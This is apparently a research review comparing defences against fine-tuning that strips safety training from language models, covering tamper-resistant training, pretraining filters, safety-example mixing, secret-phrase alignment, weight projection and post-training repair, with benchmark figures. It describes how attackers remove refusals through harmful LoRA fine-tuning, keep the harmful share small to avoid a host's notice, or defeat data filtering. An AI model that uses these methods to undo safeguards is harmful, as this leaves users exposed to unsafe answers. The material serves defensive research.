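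The team also applied seven alignment-stage defences itself, each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It largely reused the designers' code for TAR and Targeted Vaccine. Booster, which tries to make each harmful training step less effective, ended up within 0.04 of the undefended average under malicious tampering on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, as did CRL and two other methods. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

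Targeted Vaccine did worse. On the Llama models, it and a data-rewriting method called CTRL cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, and tampering still produced average scores of 0.70 or more. This comparison may be a little unfair to both. The Targeted Vaccine paper measured usefulness only after a customer's fine-tuning, so the model may never have been meant to answer exam questions straight after safety training. CTRL's damage seems to come from its training data, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data caused a similar collapse.

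### A short job with a few bad examples

These defences used the default settings from their original papers, and several of their designers had planned for weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried a gentler test, with at most 64 training steps and harmful examples making up 2% of the data. They searched for the most damaging training job within those limits, tuned each defence against it, and searched again for attacks on the tuned model.

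Under weaker tampering, Booster cut the post-attack StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. A simplified version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After full-strength harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, all these models scored at least 0.82, with or without the defences.

The gentle test resembles fine-tuning by a careless customer, such as the tutoring firm that trains on forum answers it hasn't read. If each training step uses 16 transcripts, 64 steps cover 1,024 transcripts, about 20 of them harmful. The test also resembles deliberate misuse of a hosted service by someone who keeps the harmful share small to avoid attention. It is very different from fine-tuning by someone who has downloaded the weights and can train on harmful data alone.

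Even for the careless customer, 64 steps is a short run. Three passes over 3,000 transcripts would take about 560 steps at the same batch size. The 2% contamination rate is also low for this research, since *SafeTuneBed* used 5% for its mild condition and 30% for its severe one. The team changed the length of training and the share of harmful data together, so these results don't show whether Booster's protection would last through an ordinary fine-tuning job.

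Tuning also reduced the accuracy lost to the defences. Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 14 percentage points with default settings and by 8 with tuned settings, which is still a large loss for a model that starts at about 45%. A developer that wants Booster for its careless customers should expect to pay for a search for settings on its own model, and then to check how the selected settings affect everyone else.

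### Does ordinary post-training help?

Ordinary instruction and refusal training seemed to make models in the Qwen3 family harder to tamper with, but those in the Llama 3 family easier. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores after malicious tampering, as graded by a small model that the team used to check its main results.

| Model | Pretrained | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
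| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The main grader, GPT-4o-mini, gave higher scores overall but showed the same reversal. It also graded refusals separately from answer quality, which helps explain the reversal. At 8 billion parameters, the pretrained and released Llama models both refused 10% of requests after tampering, but the released model wrote slightly more specific and convincing answers when it complied. Instruction training had made it better at answering questions, and it kept that skill after tampering but lost most of its refusals.

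The released Qwen3-4B kept more of its refusals than the pretrained version, 15% against 9%. But at 8 billion parameters the difference was only 11% against 10%, and most of the released model's advantage came from poorer answers, which are hard to count as safety. Answer quality also affects comparisons by size. The pretrained Qwen3-0.6B scored lower than the pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, although it refused about as often, because its harmful answers were of lower quality.

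Ordinary refusal training can't be relied on to resist tampering. Alibaba hasn't published enough about Qwen's safety training to show which part of it might have helped the model resist.

The study has two main limits. First, most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters, although the team ran a few tests on larger ones. Under harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81. Greater size gave no protection in those tests. Second, the team studied only defences that make a model refuse, not those that keep it from learning harmful information, such as filtering the pretraining text.

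### How many steps can a defence withstand?

In the best outside test result that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) know of, reported in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a defence withstood several hundred training steps. Designers often report that their own models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Ordinary safety training tends to give way within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

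The gap between the designers' and outsiders' results may be smaller than it looks, because one training step can use many examples. At 16 examples per step, 5,000 examples take only about 310 steps. Several hundred steps is still a low barrier, and about what the tutoring firm would use to fine-tune on its lessons. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 considers tamper-resistant training promising but so far hard to achieve robustly.

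Few developers publish their own tests of how much protection survives attempts to remove it. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language model families of 2025. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with results from fine-tuning attacks. Some of the other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

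Pretraining filters appear to be the exception to the several-hundred-step rule, since O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance over 10,000 steps. However, the team was attacking its own models, and O'Brien and Casper are the first two names on both papers. The attack was also cheap, taking about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or roughly $100 if rental costs $3 per GPU-hour. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say it is unclear whether the need for suitable training text would hold an attacker back. They also cite a 2025 study by Eric Wallace and colleagues in which filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss.

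In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) independently fine-tuned O'Brien's filtered and unfiltered models on the biology exam for 293 steps. They also repeated the attack on the filtered model after some preparation that took little compute and did not change how the model answered before fine-tuning. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

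| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with preparation | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the questions used in training, the preparation eliminated the filter's advantage. Rosati and colleagues also reversed the advantage by preparing the unfiltered model to learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude at one point that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance.

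The column for new questions supports a weaker conclusion. A model may be able to answer a question from the training set from memory alone, but it needs some knowledge of the subject to answer a new one. On new questions, the filtered model still trailed by six points. That gap could be chance, since there were only three runs and their results varied by about five points. The test was also far shorter than 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they say that their result rules out a guarantee based on missing information alone, but not the usefulness of filtering. A developer should treat the 10,000 steps as a result against one kind of attack, and expect a resourceful attacker to need fewer.

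Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers applied them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining text and used some of them for occasional reversed training steps, which lowered the probability the model assigned to medical text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text did.

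At about a billion parameters, the model with only the filter caught up after 0.10 million tokens, while the one with the reverse steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The ratio was only three to one at the smallest model size, so the method may improve with scale, although the largest model used a gentler setting. General performance hardly suffered, but the model got somewhat worse at ordinary biology.

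Both figures are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien's attack. The two studies are compatible, because predicting medical text about as well as before is an easier target than recovering rare facts for an exam. But they show how much a claim of resistance depends on what the tester counts as a successful attack. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the attacks on their own method, and the record of earlier defences suggests waiting for someone else to attack it.

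## What can a provider do during and after a customer's fine-tuning?

A provider that trains the tutor on its own servers can add to the safety work done before release. It can check the transcripts, change how the model learns from them, repair the finished tutor, and test it before any pupil uses it.

The tutoring firm first needs a host. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service, and Microsoft's February extension was for existing customers. In 2025, customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Amazon's Nova models through Bedrock. The firm should ask each host whether it now takes new customers and which safety checks it runs.

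### Screening the data

To screen a job, the provider runs a classifier over the customer's examples and removes the ones it flags or rejects the whole job. This should catch many of the harmful answers that the tutoring firm copied from a forum without reading. Customers who deliberately try to get harmful data past a screen can sometimes succeed.

The size of the fine-tuning job also matters. *Antibody* (Nguyen et al.) reports that adding more data to a mathematics data set, while keeping the harmful share at 20%, made the model better at mathematics but also more harmful. A filter that misses a fixed percentage of harmful examples therefore leaves a bigger problem in a large job than in a small one.

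Nguyen and colleagues suggest reducing the influence of suspicious examples during training instead of removing them beforehand. Their method uses what the model learned in safety training to identify which examples in each batch look harmful. An example flagged by mistake loses some influence but stays in the data. The drawback is that the method relies on the same safety training it is meant to protect, so it also includes a pre-release step, similar to Booster, that makes the model slow to learn from harmful examples.

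### Mixing in safety examples

Screening does not stop harmless data from weakening refusals. To counter this, the provider can add harmful requests paired with refusals to the firm's transcripts, so that the model has to keep refusing in order to do well in training. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that a 3% share of such examples made a LLaMA model substantially safer without lowering its scores much on standard benchmarks. Later papers call this approach SafeInstr.

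The 3% came to a few hundred examples, which implies a data set of ten thousand or more. For a firm with 3,000 transcripts, 3% is only 90 examples, and the provider can't assume that 90 would be enough. But Bianchi and colleagues found that too much safety training made models refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so the provider can't add as many examples as possible either. A tutor with this problem might refuse to explain to a history pupil how the guillotine worked.

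Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, from *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024), aims to make the safety examples more effective. The provider puts a secret phrase before the standing instructions in each safety example and leaves the customer's examples unchanged. During training, the model learns to connect the phrase with safe answers. When the tutor is in use, the provider silently adds the phrase to every conversation.

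The phrase has to be hard to guess, because a customer who knew it could try to break the connection. The provider also has to control the model in use, because a customer who receives the weights can run the model without the phrase. The connection also doesn't always form. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *SafeGrad* on customer data that was 5% to 25% harmful. It cut Llama-3-8B's average harmfulness score from 53% to 6%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 46% to 42%.

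### GR-SAP: safety examples from the model itself

The provider also needs safety examples. Those from the model's original safety training are the obvious choice, but developers rarely publish them, so a host that trains another company's open-weight model usually doesn't have them. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model write replacements.

A provider can prompt the released model to write requests on safety topics and then answer them. The provider discards requests that are duplicates, off topic, or unusually predictable or garbled. A separate safety classifier then checks the answers. The provider replaces each unsafe answer with a safe one and labels the case "difficult". Difficult cases make up half of the safety examples if there are enough of them.

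By default, safety examples are 10% of the training data. If *r* is that share, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[-\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\big]+\frac{r}{1-r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safety}}\big[-\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where θ′ stands for the weights during fine-tuning, *x* for a request and *y* for its answer. At 10%, the average loss on the safety examples counts for one ninth as much as the average loss on the customer's. Fang and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed, so a firm with 3,000 transcripts would train on 2,700 of them and 300 safety examples.

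They fine-tuned four models on each of five harmless data sets, covering mathematics, common sense and medicine. The table gives the average harmfulness score across the five. The team also mixed in two public safety data sets, AEGIS and BeaverTails, at 10%.

| Model | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
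| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

A provider that picks the wrong public data set can make a model less safe than if it had used no safety data. This happened with BeaverTails, which left three of the four models far less safe. GR-SAP helped all four. On OLMo2, the only one of the four whose original safety data is public, GR-SAP did about as well as that data (0.5% against 0.6%).

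GR-SAP mostly changed accuracy on the customer's task by less than a percentage point. Llama-3-8B solved 65.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems with GR-SAP and 65.2% without it. But with GR-SAP, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions.

For Llama-3-8B, GR-SAP mostly works by teaching the model to refuse requests that it used to answer. Fang and colleagues present their data as a stand-in for the original safety data, but when the model's own answers were left uncorrected, the harmfulness score was 5.9%, hardly better than with no safety data. Leaving out the unsafe answers lowered the score to 5.0%, and replacing them with safe ones lowered it to 0.6%. Teaching the model these refusals is useful, but it is new safety training, and it depends on how well the classifier finds unsafe answers.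 The team also scored the finished models with a safety classifier, so some of the improvement may come from training the models to satisfy that kind of classifier.

When the share of safety data rose from 10% to 30%, Llama-3-8B's harmfulness score on one set of difficult prompts rose from 0.9% to 8.1% after GSM8K training. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much extra data makes the model worse at distinguishing what to refuse. Alternatively, the larger share may have contained proportionally fewer difficult cases, because these came from the model's unsafe answers, which were typically less than 10% of what it wrote. A provider could test this by keeping the proportion of difficult cases fixed as the share of safety data increases.

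### When acceptable data teaches bad advice

Mixing in safety examples works by reinforcing what the model should refuse. It helps less when the customer's data teaches behaviour that is appropriate in the training examples but wrong in other contexts. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, September 2026) shows how this can happen.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write 1,000 acceptable training examples on each of three topics, and 1,000 test questions in which the same behaviour would be wrong. In one example, the training data contains advice that researchers keep their data so that others can reproduce the work, and the test question is about what a mobile app should do with its users' data. The researchers removed the few training examples that another model judged unacceptable, so an ordinary filter would be unlikely to stop the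 rest. They then fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models. The table shows the share of answers judged misaligned, as a range across the four models.

| Training data | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
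| Factual descriptions of dangerous acts | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Bakman and colleagues then tried the usual remedy of adding safety examples to the privacy task. They used between 500 and 4,000 safe answers from a general safety data set and, separately, the 2,483 examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. Neither reliably reduced the problem, even when safety examples outnumbered training examples four to one. However, about 50 good answers to privacy questions returned the models to their starting level.

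This is compatible with GR-SAP's results because Fang and colleagues measured whether models comply with harmful requests, while Bakman and colleagues mostly measured whether models give bad advice in reply to ordinary questions. Learning to refuse a request for a weapon doesn't teach a model that patients' records and research data call for different advice.

The misalignment seems to arise because the model represents the training and test questions similarly. Their internal representations were already similar before fine-tuning, and the training shifted both in similar directions. When the researchers reduced this overlap during training, the misalignment dropped in most settings. Rewording the test questions helped only a little, so shared vocabulary isn't the main cause.

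The tests are close to a worst case, because the researchers wrote each test question to match a training example. But they also found a milder effect with Dolly, the public data set that weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Training on 391 Dolly examples that ask the model to choose between options, such as vehicles, made models more willing to choose between groups of people. Training on 391 random Dolly examples had a smaller effect.

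The tutoring firm could run into the same problem. If its lessons praise pupils for sharing their notes with the whole class, the tutor might become too relaxed about a pupil who wants to share a friend's phone number. Fifty examples about privacy would probably fix that, but only if someone anticipates the problem. The provider could also put good examples in the prompt when the tutor is in use, which removed nearly all of the effect in most of the experiments, but this also requires knowing which examples to write. A general instruction to pay attention to context improved results on privacy by up to six percentage points and sometimes worsened them on the other two topics.

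### Lisa: limiting drift

A provider can also restrict how far the weights move. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) began by alternating some training steps on safety examples with some on the customer's data.

Alternating between training on the customer's data and training on safety data worked only if the provider spent many steps on safety. In a test with 10% harmful data, the harmfulness score was 51.6% with no safety steps, 48.4% with 100 safety steps out of every 1,000, and 37.3% with 900. The score was 34.0% without any customer training, so the starting model wasn't very safe. With few safety steps, each turn on the customer's data moved the weights a long way, and the next turn on safety data couldn't move them back.

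Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving away from where the last turn ended. Let *f* be the loss on the safety examples, *h* the loss on the customer's examples and *w* the weights. Each round solves

$$v=\arg\min_w\Big[f(w)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|w-u\|^2\Big]$$

$$u'=\arg\min_w\Big[h(w)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|w-v\|^2\Big]$$

The first line is the turn on safety data, which starts from the weights *u* that the customer's last turn produced and ends at *v*. The second line is the customer's turn, which starts from *v* and ends at *u*′, where the next round begins. The added penalty, called a proximal term, pulls the weights back toward where the turn started. Its gradient is ρ times the distance moved, so the pull doubles when the distance doubles. A larger ρ strengthens the pull, which protects safety but slows the customer's learning.

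The team proved that, under certain assumptions, the process converges to a point where the gradients of the two losses cancel out if ρ is larger than *L*, an upper bound on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. This doesn't prove the model is safe, because the safety loss covers only the provider's own examples, and the customer's loss still falls when the model learns any harmful answers in the customer's data. In the experiments, the penalty lowered the harmfulness score by up to 6.5 points compared with alternation alone, and reduced task accuracy by at most 0.43 points.

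### Safe LoRA: projecting the update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, let the customer's training run normally and then trim the update it produced. Their method needs no safety examples, only the weights of the released model and of the pretrained model behind it. For each layer, they subtract one from the other:

$$V=W_{\text{released}}-W_{\text{pretrained}}$$

The idea is that *V* shows the direction in which safety training moved the weights. The customer's LoRA update, Δ*W*, may point somewhere else. The method projects it onto the directions in *V* using

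$$\hat C=V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

and replaces Δ*W* with ĈΔ*W* in the layers where the two differ most. To find those layers, it calculates the similarity

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\hat C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|\hat C\Delta W\|_F}$$

which is 1 if the projection leaves the direction of the update unchanged. The provider chooses a threshold, and every layer that falls below it gets the projected update. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed this in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%.

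There is a problem with the exact formula. If *V* is square, as it is for the parts of Llama-2-7B that the team trained, the inverse exists only when *V* itself has an inverse. In that case

$$V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}=VV^{-1}(V^{\top})^{-1}V^{\top}=I$$

and the projection does nothing. Hsu and colleagues still report good results with it, which presumably depend on how their software handled the inverse. They also offer a version that is about 250 times faster to compute, *C* = *VV*ᵀ/‖*V*‖, and it often did slightly better. This one does change the update. But it isn't a true projection, and if the entries of *V* are small, it shrinks the update as well as turning it. Some of the safety may come simply from undoing part of the customer's training in the chosen layers.

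In Safe LoRA's original tests, the training data consisted solely of 100 harmful examples, and the repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmfulness grade of 1.06 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. In *Q-realign*, a different team (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) got much weaker results. They trained the same model on Alpaca's everyday instructions with 10% harmful examples mixed in, and Safe LoRA only reduced the harmfulness score from 44% to 34%. *V* contains everything the model learned about following instructions as well as about safety, so an update can fit the directions in *V* well without being safe.

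### SafeGrad: removing the conflict at each step

SafeGrad intervenes at every training step. At each one, the provider calculates two gradients, one from a batch of the customer's examples and one from a batch of safety examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps with the customer's task would make the model less safe. SafeGrad then removes the part of the customer's gradient *c* that opposes the safety gradient *s*:

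$$c'=c-\frac{c\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, the customer's gradient is (3, −1), and the safety gradient is (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so the formula changes the customer's gradient to (3, 0). The model still learns everything that doesn't conflict with safety. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient multiplied by a setting ρ, so with ρ = 1 the final gradient is (3, 1).

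Yi and colleagues also keep a frozen copy of the released model and penalise any difference between its next-word probabilities and those of the model being fine-tuned on the safety prompts. This gives the model much more information per example than training it to repeat set refusals. With only ten safety examples, the harmfulness score was 4.6%, compared with 31.5% when they used ordinary refusals.

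They compared SafeGrad with the other methods on Gemma-3-4B, using 1,000 training examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful. The table gives results for GSM8K, the task closest to the tutoring firm's, averaged over those harmful shares. PTST, a method by Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues, leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during training and adds them when the model is in use.

| Method | Harmfulness score | GSM8K accuracy |
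|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.2% | 60.0% |
| SafeInstr | 20.9% | 56.2% |
| Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Lisa | 8.2% | 61.8% |
| PTST | 6.8% | 57.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.8% | 66.2% |

SafeGrad was best on both measures. Its higher accuracy is surprising, and may come from the pull towards the released model, which could also preserve some of that model's mathematical ability. PTST also deserves attention because it changes only the prompt and adds no training.

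The other methods' results depend heavily on the share of harmful data. On film reviews, when 5% of the data was harmful, SafeInstr's harmfulness score was 3.1%, slightly better than SafeGrad's 3.3%. When 25% was harmful, SafeInstr's score rose to 37.5%, while SafeGrad's barely changed. A provider with a decent filter will mostly see jobs with little harmful data, for which plain mixing may be good enough.

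The gradient correction probably does little for a customer with clean data, since Yi and colleagues found that the two gradients hardly conflict in that case, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. The benign tutoring firm's protection then comes from the added safety gradient, a refined form of mixing. The team took its harmful training data, safety examples and test prompts from versions of one collection, so the provider should also test the method on requests from elsewhere.

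### Antidote: deleting harmful weights

All the methods that act during training depend on the customer's settings. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) found that Lisa and several other defences weakened when the customer used a large learning rate or made many passes through the data, as some tasks require. Lisa also sometimes stopped the customer's training from working. After training on 1,000 film reviews with Lisa, the model classified only 34% of reviews correctly, compared with 95% without a defence. In Yi and colleagues' tests with the same number of film reviews, the model reached 94% with Lisa, so a provider would have to tune the method carefully.

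Antidote waits until training has finished and then deletes the weights that seem most responsible for harmful answers. To find them, it runs 2,000 harmful examples through the model and scores each weight:

$$h_j=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}|w_j|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

Here *w_j* is the weight, *X_j* is the signal that reaches it while the model processes example *X*, and *D* is the set of harmful examples. A large weight that regularly receives a strong signal gets a high score. The method sets the highest-scoring 20% of weights to zero, or 5% for GSM8K.

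Averaged over data sets with between 0% and 50% harmful examples, Antidote reduced the harmfulness score from 73.5% to 60.9% and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%. That was the lowest average harmfulness score of the methods the team compared, but a model that gives unsafe answers to three fifths of harmful requests is still unfit for uses such as tutoring schoolchildren. With clean data, Antidote didn't help (52.9% against 52.3%). Its scoring rule also uses only harmful text, so it may remove weights that are important for writing any sentence. The accuracy test, labelling film reviews as positive or negative, wouldn't reveal much of that damage.

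### Adding safety back

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, train a copy of the released model on 500 harmful examples to make it unsafe, and record how its weights change. Reversing that change gives a direction that should restore safety when added to a customer's model. Adding all of it, as an earlier method called RESTA does, can severely reduce the model's performance on the customer's task. On a task that sorts questions by topic, RESTA cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 63% to 25%.

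LSSF therefore adds only the part of the change that matters most for safety. To find that part, it runs 128 harmful requests with refusals through the released model and picks out the main patterns in each layer's activity. On the same task, accuracy was 64%, and the model's refusal rate for harmful requests in one standard test rose from 4% to 100%. Lisa reached 89% refusals and 45% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues measured safety by refusals of harmful requests, so the 100% score does not show how often the repaired model refuses harmless ones.

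Tan and colleagues' Q-realign makes the repair during quantization, a step many providers already take before putting a model into service. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. Q-realign takes safety into account when choosing the settings for this process.

The method starts from the observation that a safe model's internal activity differs clearly between harmful and harmless requests, and that fine-tuning blurs the difference. For each layer of the released model, the provider fits a simple linear formula that separates the two. When it later quantizes the tutor, it looks for settings that leave the activity for harmless requests as it was, while moving the activity for harmful requests back to the correct side. For a harmful request, the loss is

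$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{h}}+b)}\big)$$

where **ĥ** is the layer's activity after quantization and **w** and *b* come from the linear formula. The loss approaches zero as the activity moves further onto the harmful side. The provider needs harmful requests for this, but no answers to them, and it can reuse the formulas for every customer of the same released model.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Alpaca, Q-realign lowered the average harmfulness score from 37.3% to 7.6%, compared with 14.6% for Lisa and 30.5% for Safe LoRA. With clean data, the score fell from 3.1% to 0.8%. After GSM8K training with 10% harmful examples, it fell from 21.5% to 3.5%, while accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.6%. Tan and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, so Q-realign's value for a large commercial model is unknown.

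Repair after fine-tuning has a practical advantage over defences applied during training. If someone discovers that the tutor gives unsafe answers, a provider can use Q-realign to fix the existing model without training it again, whereas with Lisa or SafeGrad it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the transcripts.

### Testing before the tutor goes into service

The provider should test the exact version that pupils will use. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment and PTST work only with the right prompt, and quantization changes the model after training. Testing the weights straight after training could therefore miss a protection that depends on the prompt or a fault that quantization introduces.

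The provider also needs many prompts to show that unsafe answers are rare. If the tutor answers 300 harmful requests with no unsafe replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If the tutor fails and the provider repairs it, the second test needs new prompts, because the repair may have fixed only the cases the first test exposed.

Standard tests would also have missed most of the damage in Bakman and colleagues' experiments. Their models gave misaligned answers to up to half of the questions on equal treatment, but to at most 1.6% of a standard set of harmless questions that sound risky. To catch the damage, the provider would have to read some of the lessons, work out what habit they reward, and write questions where that habit would be wrong. For the tutoring firm, that might take an employee an afternoon, and someone would have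 to repeat the check whenever the firm retrained the tutor on new kinds of lessons.

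## Which stage protects better when both are tested together?

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared more safety training with these later defences on the same model and with the same test questions. When the customer's data was harmless, either measure alone removed roughly 40–70% of the unsafe answers, and in three of four tests the two together removed nearly all of them. When the data was harmful or very repetitive, the combination was often no better than the later defence alone.

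### Safety data and later defences in one experiment

Meta hasn't published the safety data behind its Llama 2 chat models, so the team built its own versions of a released model from the pretrained Llama-2-7B. It trained them to follow instructions on 52,000 conversations and added from zero to 7,774 harmful prompts, each paired with the reply from Meta's chat model. This is ordinary refusal training, not an alignment-stage defence such as Vaccine.

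They then fine-tuned the models as a customer would, some on Alpaca's everyday instructions and others on SAMSum, a set of 16,000 messenger-style conversations with summaries. This training used either no defence, SafeInstr (ordinary safety examples, equal to 3% of the data) or Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (safety examples marked with a secret phrase, equal to 1%). The table gives the harmfulness scores after fine-tuning, which match those in the preprint that Hsiung and colleagues posted in 2025.

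| Customer's data | Defence during fine-tuning | No safety data before release | Full safety data before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 55.33% | 32.33% |
| Alpaca | SafeInstr | 31.67% | 21.67% |
| Alpaca | Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 26.00% | 3.67% |
| SAMSum | None | 55.67% | 29.67% |
| SAMSum | SafeInstr | 17.67% | 2.67% |
| SAMSum | Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 26.33% | 2.00% |

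The scores fit a test of 300 harmful requests, so 3.67% is 11 unsafe answers.

If a developer could use only one measure, the later defence would look slightly better. In all four comparisons, it did at least as well alone as the full safety data did alone, although the closest result (31.67% against 32.33%) differed by two answers. It also needed fewer examples: for Alpaca, about 520 at 1% and 1,560 at 3%, compared with 7,774 before release. The later defence probably has an advantage because the model keeps training on its examples until the customer's training ends, while nothing reinforces what the model learned from the earlier ones.

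But the provider has to repeat the fine-tuning defence for every customer, and it does nothing for people who use the released model without fine-tuning it. The model trained without safety data gave unsafe answers to 63.33% of the requests before any customer fine-tuned it. No serious developer would release that model, but the "no safety data" column is still useful for working out what each measure contributes.

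Neither measure clearly made the models less useful. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 graded the models' answers to ordinary questions at 5.75 out of 10 with neither measure and 5.26 with both full safety data and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment. This drop is hard to attribute to the measures because the grades for the same defence ranged from 5.24 to 7.19 as the team changed the safety data, with no obvious pattern. The SAMSum summaries were closer to the human ones with full safety data than without it.

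### Are the gains additive?

Hsiung and colleagues describe the contribution of the safety data as "additive". They mean something fairly loose by this, namely that better-chosen safety data still helped when a later defence was in use. A developer dividing a budget needs the strict meaning, in which each measure removes as many percentage points when the other is present as it does alone. If *H* is the harmfulness score, strict additivity predicts

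$$H_{\text{both}}=H_{\text{data only}}+H_{\text{defence only}}-H_{\text{neither}}$$

For Alpaca with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, this gives 32.33 + 26.00 − 55.33 = 3.00%, and the actual score was 3.67%. The next table shows the same calculation for all four pairs. Its middle columns show how many points each measure removed, first alone and then when added to the other.

| Pair | Safety data: alone / added second | Later defence: alone / added second | Predicted score | Actual score |
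|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, SafeInstr | 23.0 / 10.0 | 23.7 / 10.7 | 8.7% | 21.7% |
| Alpaca, Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 23.0 / 22.3 | 29.3 / 28.7 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| SAMSum, SafeInstr | 26.0 / 15.0 | 38.0 / 27.0 | −8.3% | 2.7% |
| SAMSum, Backdoor Enhanced Alignment | 26.0 / 24.3 | 29.3 / 27.7 | 0.3% | 2.0% |

"Additive" is accurate for Backdoor Enhanced Alignment on harmless data but wrong for SafeInstr. On SAMSum, SafeInstr couldn't have been additive because a score can't fall below zero. On Alpaca, the score had plenty of room to fall, yet each measure lowered it less than half as much with the other in place as it did alone. SafeInstr may overlap more with the earlier safety data because both teach plain refusals, while Backdoor Enhanced Alignment's secret phrase gives the model a separate cue.

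The combinations look better when measured proportionally. On Alpaca, full safety data alone left 58% of the unsafe answers, and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment alone left 47%. If each had removed the same proportion when the two were combined, the score would have been about 15%, four times the actual score. Percentage points are the better unit for a budget because each point represents the same number of unsafe answers anywhere on the scale.

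### How much safety data is worth adding?

A developer will always do some safety training, so the practical choice is how much to do. The team also trained models on random selections of 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples.

| Safety examples | At release | After Alpaca | After Alpaca with SafeInstr | After Alpaca with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.33% | 55.33% | 31.67% | 26.00% |
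| 1,000 | 21.67% | 56.33% | 30.67% | 13.00% |
| 5,000 | 6.67% | 41.33% | 23.00% | 8.67% |
| 7,774 | 3.33% | 32.33% | 21.67% | 3.67% |

The first 1,000 examples made a big difference at release, but undefended Alpaca training erased it completely. The last 2,774 lowered the score at release by only 3.3 points, so a developer looking at that result might reasonably stop at 5,000. After Alpaca training, though, those same examples made a 9-point difference.

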